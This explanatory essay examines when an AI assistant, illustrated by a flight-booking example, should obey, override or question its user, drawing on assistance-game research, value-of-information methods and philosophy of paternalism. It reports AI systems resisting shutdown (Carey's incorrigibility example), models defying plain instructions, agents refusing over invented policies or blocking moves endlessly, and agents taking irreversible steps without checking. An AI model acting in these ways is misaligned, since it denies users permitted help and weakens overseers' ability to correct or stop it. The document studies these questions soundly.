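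In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave maximum-likelihood assistants too few features or too many. Each round offered 10 options with 10 features, and the simulated users had β = 2, with the users' weights and the options' features drawn from a standard normal distribution. An assistant with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and its autonomy advantage could turn negative, meaning the user would have been better off with an assistant that always obeyed. An assistant with irrelevant features added obeyed more than one with the correct list, but it eventually reached the full advantage. A designer who is unsure what users care about should therefore include extra features rather than risk leaving out relevant ones.

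### The burn-in test

An assistant can also test its model of the user's preferences before overriding the user. In a test proposed by Milli and colleagues, the assistant obeys every order during a "burn-in" period, which lasted ten rounds in their simulations. For each order, it checks whether a maximum-likelihood assistant that had seen only that order would have followed it. If the model is good and the user rarely orders something that no preference could justify, the answer should almost always be yes. If the share of yeses is clearly below 100%, the model is probably missing a feature, and the assistant keeps obeying indefinitely. Otherwise, it begins to act on its own estimate of what the user wants.

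If four of the traveller's first ten orders were for the seven-hour flight, the duration-only assistant would score 60% and remain obedient. In the simulations, assistants with this test did better than those without it when features were missing, and equally well when no features were missing.

The test can miss the case it was designed to catch. If the daughter lives on the nine-hour route, a liking for long flights explains all ten orders, and the assistant passes with 100%. It may then override an order for a short holiday flight. The ten-order burn-in would also last two and a half years for someone who flies every three months.

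Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a more extreme counterexample. Suppose the assistant cannot tell a good action from a bad one, and always performs the bad one when it means to do either. The user keeps ordering the good action. The assistant predicts these orders perfectly, so it passes any test of this kind, but it performs the bad action forever. If the good action is shutting down, the assistant never obeys an order to stop.

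In another of Carey's examples, an assistant has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes a harmful outcome look valuable. When the error is present, it does no damage half the time, but otherwise the user loses 50 points in a game where the most anyone can win is 2. The average result is negative whatever orders the user gives. Adding a shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty assistant has no incentive to obey it. If the designers hard-code obedience to that one order, the user can average 0.9 points. Carey concludes that stopping should depend on a small, separately checked piece of code rather than on the assistant's beliefs about what the user wants. The example assumes that the assistant cannot avoid the situation in which the user can stop it.

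Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, look for missing features in another way. Their robot infers the user's preferences together with β, where a high value means a reliable user, as in the earlier formula. If every preference in the model explains the person's behaviour only at a very low β, the model is probably at fault. They tested this with a robot arm whose model covered efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. After a simulated demonstration of keeping a cup away from a person's body, the robot assigned almost equal probability to all the preferences in its model, at the lowest values of β.

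Depending on the setting, the robot should then either ask for clarification or discard the input and carry on with its task. Discarding the input is the opposite of Milli and colleagues' advice to obey. The difference makes some sense, because a push on a robot arm may be an accident, while an order to book a particular flight seldom is. A travel assistant can combine the two approaches by booking the flight the traveller ordered and leaving its estimate of their tastes unchanged.

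Bobu and colleagues add that the more preferences a robot's model can express, the more easily the robot mistakes a missing feature for slight noise, because some preference will fit almost any single choice. The robot then needs many varied choices to discover that no single preference fits them all.

### What carries over to language models

The assistant in these proofs has a written list of features and a formula for how users choose. A language model's picture of the user isn't written down and is surely incomplete, so no one can check whether it meets the theorems' conditions.

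Standard assistance games also assume that the user has a fixed preference from a set the designer lists in advance. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, object that people work out what they want as they talk. Someone may ask for cake ingredients, then settle on a vanilla cake for 12, then add that it must contain no dairy. In their method, a language model generates possible goals in words, compares them to estimate which are more likely given the conversation, and drops the unlikely ones. A person can read the resulting list of guesses, but Ma and colleagues don't claim that the method leads to the best actions, so the guarantee of a non-negative advantage doesn't apply to it.

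*AssistanceZero* (2025) reports solving complex assistance games with deep reinforcement learning, and proposes using these games to train language models after their initial training on text. This requires a model that predicts how people respond to the assistant's actions. Earlier models of this kind could differ significantly from real behaviour, and an assistant trained with one would inherit its mistakes about users.

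Milli and colleagues' results have mixed implications for language models. A language model can think of many reasons for a booking, such as a daughter in the layover city. This resembles having extra features, so it should favour obedience. But a language model also has a strong common-sense prior, which can lead it to refuse an unusual first order. The burn-in test is probably useless in its original form, because a language model can find some preference to justify nearly any order after the fact. A stricter version would require the assistant to record a prediction before each order.

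*The Pushback Paradox* (Bühler, Exler and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily twelve current models override a plain instruction, using a version of the marshmallow test, in which children choose between one sweet now and two later. In both of its tasks, the user ordered the model to choose the smaller payoff. In one, the model could take one marshmallow at once or wait and get two, and the user ordered it to take one. In the other, it could collect one marshmallow per round for 15 rounds or wait and get only three, and the user ordered it to wait.

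Seven models mostly obeyed both orders. Qwen3-30B-A3B also mostly followed both but misunderstood the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini mostly resisted both, and Opus 4.6 often said the order was a test or an attempt to manipulate it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused to take the single marshmallow and agreed to wait for the three. Bühler and colleagues interpret this as accepting correction without being exploitable. But the two models waited in all 40 of their trials, and a model that always waited, whatever the user said, would get the same score.

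The marshmallows also went to the model, so the test doesn't show what these models do when the user's own tastes are involved. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, successive releases from one company, responded to the order to wait in opposite ways.

A model that disobeys an instruction hasn't necessarily judged it to be a mistake. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) reports that models told to avoid bullet points frequently use them anyway. An assistant that keeps booking short flights against instructions could be following a similar habit.

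### Grounds for overriding

Even so, few people would want an assistant that carries out every order. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine may refuse an order if it gives its reasons, and that when it refuses for certain reasons, the user should be able to insist. The table lists the paper's reasons for refusal, with travel examples.

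| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user insist? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | The flight has sold out | No |
| Danger to the user | A doctor has advised the traveller against long flights | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | The traveller wants to pack something that could catch fire | No |
| Danger to the machine | The order requires software that could damage the assistant | In an emergency |
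| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | The traveller wants a false name on the ticket | Yes |
| Inefficiency | The assistant is busy with a more urgent booking | In an emergency |

The two safety answers are based on the principle that users can accept a risk to themselves but cannot consent for people nearby. Slavkovik and colleagues don't apply this principle consistently. They say that a person should not be able to order a robot guide dog into the path of a car, although the danger is to the person giving the order. They also let a user who accepts liability insist on an unethical or illegal act, even though one of their examples, sending phishing emails, harms people who haven't consented. Harm to others is a better basis for deciding when to override an order than the type of rule the order breaks.

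None of the rows covers an order that is merely unusual. The closest case in the paper is a robot that refuses to fetch a beer for its alcoholic owner. It refuses because the beer would do harm, which raises moral questions about interference. A user's preference for nine-hour flights gives an assistant no such reason to refuse.

The table also has no row for slips, in which the order defeats the user's own purpose. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, describes a procedure that would catch some of them. The assistant keeps track of standing goals, such as the user's safety, and works out what the user wants now and how they plan to get it. It then checks whether the plan fits those goals. If it doesn't, the assistant can propose an alternative or ask for clarification, and it overrides the order only if necessary. If the traveller has a meeting at six and orders a flight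 that lands at seven, the assistant can see the conflict without knowing what most people like. Similarly, in Mirsky's medical example, software alerts a doctor to a dose that seems wrong but leaves the prescription to the doctor.

An assistant has a reason to delay a doubtful order when a mistake could cause an irreversible loss. If a ticket is non-refundable, a wrong purchase loses the whole fare, while a short pause to check the order does little harm unless the fare is about to rise. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) describes agents that make this kind of mistake by taking an irreversible step on one confirmed item without checking the rest of the request. An assistant would do the same if it bought a non-refundable outbound ticket before checking that a return flight was available.

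The case for a firm override is strongest when the user's choice risks serious harm and the assistant has information the user lacks. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a guide dog and its handler. The handler proposes each move but can't tell harmful moves from other moves that don't reach the goal, while the dog can. The dog may only obey or refuse, and refusing leaves both where they are. If a safe route to the goal exists, the pair reaches the goal when both play their best strategies.

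When there is no safe route, the handler and dog can end up in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap. The handler keeps proposing moves, the dog keeps blocking the harmful ones, and they never arrive. The dog is still doing well by its own measure, because it earns a reward for each harmful move it blocks. A travel assistant with a similar reward could reject one risky itinerary after another and never get the traveller home.

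### How far to trust an assistant's view of slips

All of these grounds require the assistant to recognise a mistake or a danger, and it will sometimes see one that isn't there. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 70B found fault with 47% of correct database queries, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 33%, o1-preview with 7% and o3-mini with none. Each was tested on only 15 correct queries, so the differences between them could be chance. They are also older models.

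When real slips are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose an assistant catches 85% of slips, the share of faulty queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught in that test, and raises a false alarm on 7% of correct orders. If 2% of the traveller's orders are slips, only about one alarm in five will be real. With a false alarm rate of 33%, it would be one in twenty. If the assistant overrode the traveller at every alarm, it would mostly undo correct bookings, but pausing to mention the problem would usually waste only a few seconds.

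An assistant can also raise a false alarm by assuming a rule that doesn't exist. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses* describes agents that decided without any basis that a user's combination of requests was against policy, and refused something they could have done.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that more data on the traveller's choices won't settle which orders are mistakes. They also used an earlier theorem to show that if an assistant assumes nothing about how people err, then whatever it does, there is some possible reward function under which its loss is at least half of the worst loss any assistant could cause.

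An assistant that relies on its common-sense prior is most confident that it has found a slip when the order is unusual. After the traveller's first order for a long flight, the earlier calculation gives an 83% probability that they prefer short flights and chose badly. It gives the same probability for everyone who really likes long flights when they first order one, and for them the conclusion is always wrong. A duplicate ticket or a return date before the departure date is better evidence of a slip, because it would look wrong whichever flight length the traveller prefers.

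## When a question is worth asking

When the assistant can't tell whether a surprising choice reflects a taste, a hidden reason or a slip, it can ask the traveller. Asking avoids both overriding them and repeating their mistake, but it takes some of the time the assistant was supposed to save. The value of information is how much better the assistant expects its decision to be after hearing the answer. The assistant should ask if that improvement is worth more than the time the question takes.

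### The formula and the traveller's case

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define the value of a question q as:

*VoI(q) = [P(y₁) × V(b₁) + P(y₂) × V(b₂) + …] − V(b)*

Here b is the assistant's current belief, and V(b) is the expected value of the best action under that belief. The possible answers are y₁, y₂, …, and b₁, b₂, … are the beliefs the assistant would hold after hearing them. For each answer, the assistant works out what it would do and the expected value of doing it, then averages these values, weighted by how likely each answer is. If every answer would lead to the same action, the question has no value, however much the assistant might learn from it.

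Suppose the traveller has always chosen their own flights and now leaves the next booking to the assistant. A right booking is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, asking a question subtracts 0.1, and the traveller answers truthfully. Before seeing any choices, the assistant puts the probability that the traveller prefers long flights at 5%. Booking the short flight is then worth 0.95, and booking after an answer is worth 1 before the deduction for asking, so the question is worth 0.05. With only two kinds of flight and a truthful answer, a question is always worth the probability that the assistant would otherwise book the wrong kind, multiplied by the value lost through that mistake.

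The table applies this to the beliefs from the simplest version of the earlier odds calculation. In the last two columns, the traveller loses 4 points for a wrong booking instead of earning nothing.

| Long bookings seen | Belief in the unusual taste | Value of asking | Best response | Value of asking if a wrong booking costs 4 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.05 | Book short | 0.25 | Ask |
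| 1 | 17% | 0.17 | Ask | 0.87 | Ask |
| 2 | 46% | 0.46 | Ask | 2.29 | Ask |
| 3 | 77% | 0.23 | Ask | 1.14 | Ask |
| 4 | 93% | 0.07 | Book long | 0.35 | Ask |

The assistant should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure at the lower stakes, or less than 98% sure at the higher stakes. At the higher stakes, it asks at every stage in the table and stops only after a fifth long booking. With a fixed rule such as "ask below 90% confidence", it would ask too rarely about tickets the traveller can't return.

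The penalty of 0.1 for asking is an assumption, and the results depend on it. With a penalty of 0.25 and the lower stakes, the assistant would ask only after two long bookings. With a penalty of 0.04, it would ask at every stage. The results also depend on how reliable the traveller's answer is. If it is right only 90% of the time, perhaps because the traveller replies without thinking, the assistant should ask after two or three long bookings but not after one.

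The table also covers only the next trip. If the traveller leaves the next three bookings to the assistant and one answer settles all of them, the question is worth 0.15 even at the start.

Whether a question is worth asking depends on the trip. After three long work bookings, the earlier calculation that allowed for a hidden constraint gave a 31% chance that the traveller likes long flights, a 60% chance that a constraint explains the bookings and a 9% chance that they were slips. For another work trip, the long flight is right under either of the first two explanations, so a question is worth only 0.09 and the assistant should book the flight without asking. For a holiday, the long flight is right only if the traveller likes long flights, and asking about that is worth 0.31. Asking instead whether an employer restricts the work bookings would be worth about 0.22, because if the answer were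 no, the assistant still could not tell a taste for long flights from slips.

### Letting a language model estimate the numbers

In practice, the assistant isn't given the probabilities, so Dong and colleagues have a language model estimate them. The model first assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, it then estimates how a user with each of those wants would answer. The method adds each imagined answer to the conversation and has the model estimate the probabilities again, which supplies the beliefs the formula needs. The questions are yes-or-no or multiple-choice to keep the number of answers small. If no question would help enough to justify asking it, the assistant acts.

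They tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases from a doctor-patient conversation, shopping online from a vague request, and recommending flights. The flight task was based on Qiu and colleagues' task, except that the model could also ask the user questions before recommending a flight.

The alternatives were to ask nothing, ask a fixed number of questions, let the model decide whether to ask, or ask until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. In 18 of 20 conditions, the value-of-information method matched or beat the best of these, even though the researchers had tuned the number of questions and the threshold for each condition. It also responded to the stakes. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, and the method kept asking about diseases for several rounds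 after the confidence-threshold method had stopped.

The method did less well when the penalty for asking a question was higher. In the animal and disease tasks with Gemini, its biggest lead was 1.36 points, with a penalty of 0.05 per question. At a penalty of 0.10, it fell 0.90 points behind the best alternative. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an assistant that asked nothing scored 0. An assistant with accurate estimates would not, on average, lose more from asking questions than it gained from the answers, so the model was probably overestimating how much the answers would help. Its probabilities were also less accurate for diseases than for animals. The researchers supplied the possible actions and questions in advance, so the test measures how well the method chooses among questions, but not whether a model can think of good ones.

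### Asking now or being corrected later

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called REVOIR that does not need a fixed list. A language model writes its guesses about the user's intent as sentences and scores how well each one fits the conversation. It then proposes several questions, simulates the answer that a user with each intent would give, and estimates how much that answer would improve its next action.

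REVOIR also considers that the user may correct the assistant. If correction is easy, acting first can be better than asking, because most users will have nothing to correct. Suppose the traveller always notices a wrong booking, and the total loss from fixing it is 0.3. The assistant should then ask only if its chance of being wrong, multiplied by 0.3, is more than 0.1. This is true after two long bookings but not after one or three. If the ticket is non-refundable, there is no easy correction and the original calculation applies.

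The researchers tested this with ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a story filmed several times. With a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a generous allowance for long messages, REVOIR asked an average of 5.6 questions when its first answer was final and 2.6 when the simulated user could correct it. In the second case, it received an average of 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about equally good. The other methods asked more questions when corrections were possible. One of them was a version of REVOIR that tried to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible, even if this wouldn't improve the answer.

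Acting first works only if users notice mistakes, and Yang's experiment with the cancellation letters suggests that they may not. Acting first also requires permission. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats staying silent, asking, helping and acting as options in a single decision, but requires an agent to verify its permission rather than infer it from the user's behaviour. An assistant that is 98% sure the traveller wants the long flight may still need to ask before it pays.

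REVOIR's clearest success was on simulated cooking tasks, in which each user had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model that earlier researchers trained to ask questions in these tasks satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

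These results depended partly on examples of other test users' preferences, which the researchers put in the prompt. Such examples help least with a user who is unlike those others. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as always asking, but with one eleventh of the questions. All the users were simulated.

### How often models ask without a calculation

More reasoning does not seem to lead ordinary models to the same behaviour. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above the low setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. They found similar trends in other reasoning models. The models seemed to use the extra reasoning to try to write a better answer, not to check whether they had understood the request.

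In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025), reasoning models asked for missing information in only about 25% of cases, or about 50% when told to ask. When they did ask, they usually asked about the right thing. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) gave 21 models up to five turns to find out how a simulated user wanted something explained, and the models asked 1.42 questions on average. In 29% of cases, the personalised answer suited the user less well than a generic one.

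Some models ask too many questions and others too few. In *LHAW* (2026), a test of long tasks with missing details, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked any, while Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that results on programming tasks often levelled off or got worse as the number of questions grew, partly because the answers added irrelevant material. An instruction to "ask more often" would therefore help some models and make others worse.

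### Too sure to ask

The value-of-information rule works poorly for atypical users because the assistant computes the value of a question from its own beliefs. If it gives a user's unusual taste almost no probability, it expects that the answer won't change what it does.

Suppose the assistant's prior that a traveller prefers long flights is 0.1%, when 5% of travellers actually do. After three long bookings, it puts the probability at only 6%. It values the question at 0.06, which is too low to justify asking, so it books the short flight. But with the correct prior, the probability is 77%, so the assistant is wrong about most of the travellers who have made these three bookings. It first asks after the fourth long booking, and would never ask if its prior were exactly zero.

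A low prior can be correct. If only one traveller in a thousand liked long flights, the assistant would be right not to ask after three bookings, even though the few who did like them would get the wrong flight. A prior is faulty when it is lower than the facts justify, and the assistant can't detect this from the prior itself. A model that also gives a user's choices too little weight, as many did in the flight tests, will take even longer to ask.

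REVOIR's design can overlook users with unusual preferences. In the factual-question test, the language model listed only the five interpretations it found most plausible, and REVOIR simulated answers only from users with one of those five. If a preference for long flights isn't on the list, no simulated traveller will mention it. REVOIR also estimates the chance of a correction from its own confidence, so an overconfident assistant underestimates how likely users are to correct it. REVOIR performed well when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it with an inattentive user, who brushed off some questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." But that test covered unhelpful answers, and an atypical user may give clear ones if the assistant asks.

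### Treating surprise as a reason to ask

One remedy is for the assistant to ask a question whenever the user's behaviour is surprising, regardless of the question's computed value. This requires the right definition of surprise. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2019), a study of curiosity in recommender systems, distinguishes the gap between what someone expected and what happened from the change in what they know.

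The second definition would not help an overconfident assistant, because the less an assistant's belief changes, the lower its measured surprise. *Topic-Level Bayesian Surprise and Serendipity for Recommender Systems* (2023) measures surprise as the distance between the prior and the posterior, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first long booking produces a surprise of about 0.15 bits for an assistant with a 5% prior, but only about 0.004 bits for one with a 0.1% prior.

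An assistant can better decide when to ask by checking how unlikely it thought the user's choices were. The assistant with the 0.1% prior expects nearly every traveller to prefer short flights and to book a long one by mistake only 20% of the time. It therefore expects two long bookings in a row about 4% of the time, and three in a row less than 1% of the time. If it asks whenever it sees something it thought less than 5% likely, it will ask after two long bookings instead of four. This works even if its prior for the true explanation is zero, because it only has to notice that its predictions are failing.

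False alarms would do little harm here. About 4% of people who prefer short flights would get an unnecessary question after their first two trips, an average loss of 0.004 per person. There would be more false alarms over many trips, and any exact sequence of bookings becomes improbable if it is long enough, so the assistant should compare the number of long flights with the number it expected. It should also update its expectations after an answer. Once the traveller has said they like long flights, the assistant should treat only short bookings as unexpected.

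Alternatively, the assistant can reserve some probability for explanations it hasn't thought of. If it always starts with at least a 5% chance that the user has an unusual taste, it will ask after the first long booking, as in the table. This helps atypical users sooner but interrupts more people. One in five users who prefer short flights would get a question because of a slip on their first trip.

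### Naming the doubt

An assistant that notices a surprising choice still needs a useful question, and "Could you tell me more?" is unlikely to be one. In an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a user wants a figure from a company's accounts, and the table gives it for two years. One model asks, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeats the request, and the model answers wrongly. A model trained to ask informative questions asks which period the user means and then answers correctly. The travel assistant could likewise say that the traveller has chosen the longer flight three times and ask what made it better. That question specifies what puzzled the assistant but still lets the traveller give an unexpected reason, such as a daughter who lives in the layover city.

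*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tests the effect of telling people what a robot is unsure about. A person teaches the robot to carry a mug by guiding its arm through demonstrations. If the distance to a laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the person may not care about the laptop or may have been concentrating on something else. When the robot detects such variation, it names the feature, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop," and asks for new demonstrations.

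Twelve participants each taught the robot in three ways. In the first, it asked for more demonstrations without explanation. In the second, it first showed the movement it had learned, so that people could see and correct what it had inferred about their preferences. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. The new demonstrations improved what the robot learned only in the third, and the improvement was small, at 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Performance fell by 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two. People who had watched the robot's movement often misidentified what it had failed to learn.

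Most of the benefit came from how the robot weighted the new demonstrations. Because it had named a feature, it could assume that people were attending to it, so it gave more weight to their behaviour on that feature. Without this weighting, the named-feature demonstrations also made performance worse. When the weighting was applied in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. An assistant that asks about flight length should treat the answer as strong evidence about flight length and weak evidence about anything else.

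Naming the feature did not reduce the participants' workload. Five of them preferred to hear what the robot was unsure of, five preferred to see what it would do, and two wanted neither. A travel assistant can easily do both by showing the itinerary it would book and saying that it has assumed the traveller likes long flights but isn't sure whether this applies to holidays.

In a follow-up study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot showed people two movements and asked which they preferred. A robot that relies on everything it inferred from imperfect demonstrations uses its first questions to correct its own mistakes. To reduce this overconfidence, the robot in the study kept what it had inferred about features people had demonstrated well and discarded what it had inferred about doubtful ones. In simulations, this improved results by an average of 13% after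 five questions. When the robot wrongly classed a well-demonstrated feature as doubtful, it discarded good evidence and needed extra questions to recover.

In a test with 12 new participants, discarding doubtful beliefs and naming the doubtful feature each improved learning, and the two worked best together. But some people found it hard to judge a single feature in isolation, and in simulations the robot learned about that feature without learning how to balance it against the others. A traveller who says they like long flights hasn't said how much more they would pay for one, so asking them to choose between nine hours for $450 and five hours for $400 would be more informative.

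Neither robot would be much help to a user who cares about something unusual, because both rely on a language model to judge which features are relevant to the task. In the first study, the model was prompted to judge what "a typical human" would consider necessary. The robot excluded anything the model ruled out before it calculated anything, so it never asked about those features. If a user had a private reason to keep the mug away from the apple, the robot would not ask about it.

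### Wording that leaves both answers open

A badly worded question can also favour the typical answer. "Are you sure you don't want the faster flight?" implies that the traveller has made a mistake, and some people will give in.

This reduces the value of asking. Suppose that three in ten travellers who like long flights give in and say they want the short one, while everyone who prefers short flights says so. After three long bookings, a traveller who replies "short" is still slightly more likely to prefer the long flight. The assistant should therefore book the long flight whatever the traveller says, so the value of asking falls from 0.23 to zero. An assistant that doesn't allow for the pressure will do even worse, because it will believe the reply and book the wrong flight for those who gave in.

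In an experiment on everyday decisions, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, asked more balanced questions. Each question offered two options, each with a benefit and a drawback, and had no correct answer. For the traveller, the assistant might write: "The five-hour flight gets you there sooner but leaves at six in the morning. The nine-hour flight leaves at ten but takes up most of the day. Which suits you better?" This form avoids telling the traveller what most people choose, but Zheng and colleagues didn't measure how much it helps compared with more leading questions.

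Their experiment also showed a drawback to asking questions that the 0.1 in the traveller's case leaves out. Half of the 180 participants answered two questions before an assistant made recommendations, and the other half got them straight away. Some recommendations broke a requirement the participants had been given, such as a one-week deadline for installing a lock. Participants who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading the reply, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty replies unchanged, compared with 39% accepted by the others.

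Some of this extra trust was reasonable, because the replies followed the preferences people had just expressed. But people were also more likely to accept a faulty reply if the fault was in a part of the decision they had been asked about (60%) than if it was elsewhere (43%). A traveller who has just explained why they like long flights may be less likely to notice that the assistant has chosen one on the wrong day. If the assistant has asked about flight length, it should show the date, arrival time and fare next to the traveller's original requirements before it buys the ticket.

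## What respect for the user's autonomy requires

An assistant may have good evidence that the traveller would be happier on the five-hour flight and still have no right to book it. The question is who should decide, and better predictions can't answer that. Philosophers and economists have argued about this question since the nineteenth century, mostly about governments, doctors and employers.

Their positions differ most clearly when applied to particular users. The traveller simply likes nine-hour flights. A football supporter spends a third of their income on flying to away matches, has no savings, and says, when asked, that it is worth every penny. A saver told the assistant in January that they wanted to put money aside for a house, and has paid for a business-class upgrade on every trip since.

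### Mill's case for unusual lives

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good is not a sufficient reason. Friends may advise, argue and plead, but the person makes the final decision.

Mill argues, in part, that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider does. The outsider has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, and may misapply them even when they are true. In the simplest version of the earlier odds calculation, the presumption that people want short flights is true of 95% of travellers but false of 77% of those who have booked three long flights in a row, the people an assistant would be most tempted to correct.

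Mill also thought that unusual people benefit everyone else. In *Of Individuality, as One of the Elements of Well-Being*, the book's third chapter, he argues that people are fallible and their truths are mostly half-truths, so they need both a variety of opinions to compare and "different experiments of living". They can't find out what a way of life is worth in practice until someone tries it.

Choosing long flights is a minor experiment in living, but people also ask assistants about diets, careers and how to raise children, and one assistant may advise many millions of them. Mill feared the pressure of custom as well as the law, and an assistant that moved all its users slightly towards the typical choice would affect them much as custom does.

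Mill also thought that choosing develops judgement, as exercise develops muscles, and that someone who merely follows custom gets no practice. An assistant therefore has some reason to lay out the options when a decision matters to the user, but little reason to make the traveller compare forty itineraries if they would rather delegate the job.

An assistant with ten years of the traveller's bookings and messages might predict how they will feel after a flight better than they can. If people should decide for themselves only because they know best, they would lose the right to decide once an assistant knew better.

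Mill was writing mainly about compulsion, and an assistant that declines to book a flight hasn't compelled anyone, since the traveller can still book on the airline's website. Secretly booking a different flight is worse, because the traveller loses the chance to object. But refusing becomes more like compulsion as people come to depend on one assistant for their payments, calendar and travel.

### Checking a choice and overruling one

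Mill allowed some interference for a person's own sake. If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, a passer-by may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by may warn them but must then let them cross, unless they are a child or in no state to think.

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this into a general distinction in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism allows us to stop people from harming themselves only if their choice is substantially involuntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism also allows us to overrule a choice that is free and informed. Feinberg accepted only soft paternalism.

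A choice can be less than voluntary if someone forced it, or if it came from ignorance, a false belief, drunkenness or a passing state such as panic. A voluntary choice can still be unwise. Feinberg thought that people who are allowed to make only sensible choices don't govern their own lives.

In an earlier essay, *Legal Paternalism* (1971), he imagines a patient who asks for a drug that the doctor considers harmful. If the patient insists that the drug is safe, they disagree about a fact, and the doctor can go by the medical evidence. If the patient wants the drug *because* it is harmful, the wish is so strange that the doctor may suspect a disturbed state of mind and look into it. But if the patient knows about the harm and accepts it for the sake of the pleasure, the doctor has no error to correct. The football supporter is like this third patient.

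Feinberg therefore lets strangeness count as a reason for suspicion, but only when a choice endangers the chooser, and the suspicion justifies only an inquiry. The taste for nine-hour flights endangers nobody, so his argument doesn't support an assistant that questions it because it defies common sense. Even when an inquiry is justified, the person's answer has to be able to end it. An assistant that asked the supporter to justify every trip would be treating their earlier answers as worthless.

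Feinberg also holds that the more dangerous or irreversible a choice is, the surer we should be that it is voluntary before we let it go ahead. An assistant could follow this rule by booking a refundable ticket at once and pausing before booking a non-refundable one. The earlier calculation of when to ask leads to similar behavior, but it is based on the expected loss from a wrong booking, whereas Feinberg cares whether the decision is really the person's own.

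The difference matters when the assistant predicts well. Milli and colleagues proved that an assistant with a correct model of the user can, on average, do better than one that always obeys. Feinberg could accept the proof and still deny that the assistant may disobey, because he compares a person's authority over their own life to a nation's sovereignty over its territory, which the nation keeps even if a neighbour would govern better.

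Some philosophers defend hard paternalism. Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that people are often bad at pursuing their own goals, and that we may sometimes stop them by force when the benefit outweighs the drawbacks and nothing milder would work as well. Her main example is a ban on cigarettes. Conly wants to serve people's own long-term aims rather than replace them, so even her argument gives an assistant no reason to interfere with a harmless taste. Her argument is also mostly about laws, which have to treat everyone alike, whereas an assistant can find out whether a particular user shares the goal it would be protecting.

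### Steering without forbidding

People often make poor choices even when they are informed and sober, because they take the first option on a list or put off deciding. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed using these tendencies for people's benefit. In *Nudge* (2008), they define a nudge as any aspect of how a choice is presented that predictably changes what people do, without forbidding an option or significantly changing its cost. They call this policy libertarian paternalism because people stay free to choose, while the designer tries to make them better off by their own standards.

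Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's best-known argument is that steering people's choices is unavoidable. A cafeteria manager has to put something at the front of the counter, and diners take more of whatever is there. A random arrangement would influence them too, so the manager may as well put the fruit before the cake. Defaults can have large effects. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that about half of a company's new employees joined its pension plan when they had to sign up, compared with 86% when the company enrolled them unless they objected.

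The argument applies to an assistant that recommends flights, because some flight has to come first. Suppose 5% of travellers like long flights and the rest like short ones. In each group, 30% accept whatever comes first, and the others pick the kind they like. A random order would give 15% of all travellers the wrong flight. Always putting the short flight first would reduce this to 1.5%, but all of them would be people who like long flights.

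Once the assistant has learned about the traveller, it can serve them better by listing the nine-hour flight first. Sunstein discusses such personalised defaults in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015). They suit unusual tastes but also repeat past mistakes. A traveller who has misread the time zones three times would find the same late flight at the top of the list.

The argument that steering is unavoidable applies only to what an assistant can't avoid doing. It has to order the list, but it doesn't have to leave the long flights off or describe them unfavourably. Thaler and Sunstein also require that people can easily choose otherwise. A traveller who has to reject the five-hour flight on every trip can still get the long one, but only through repeated effort that typical users don't have to make.

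### The hidden rational self

To decide which choices leave people better off by their own standards, Thaler and Sunstein look to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control. They can't rely on actual choices alone, because the same person takes cake or fruit depending on which comes first.

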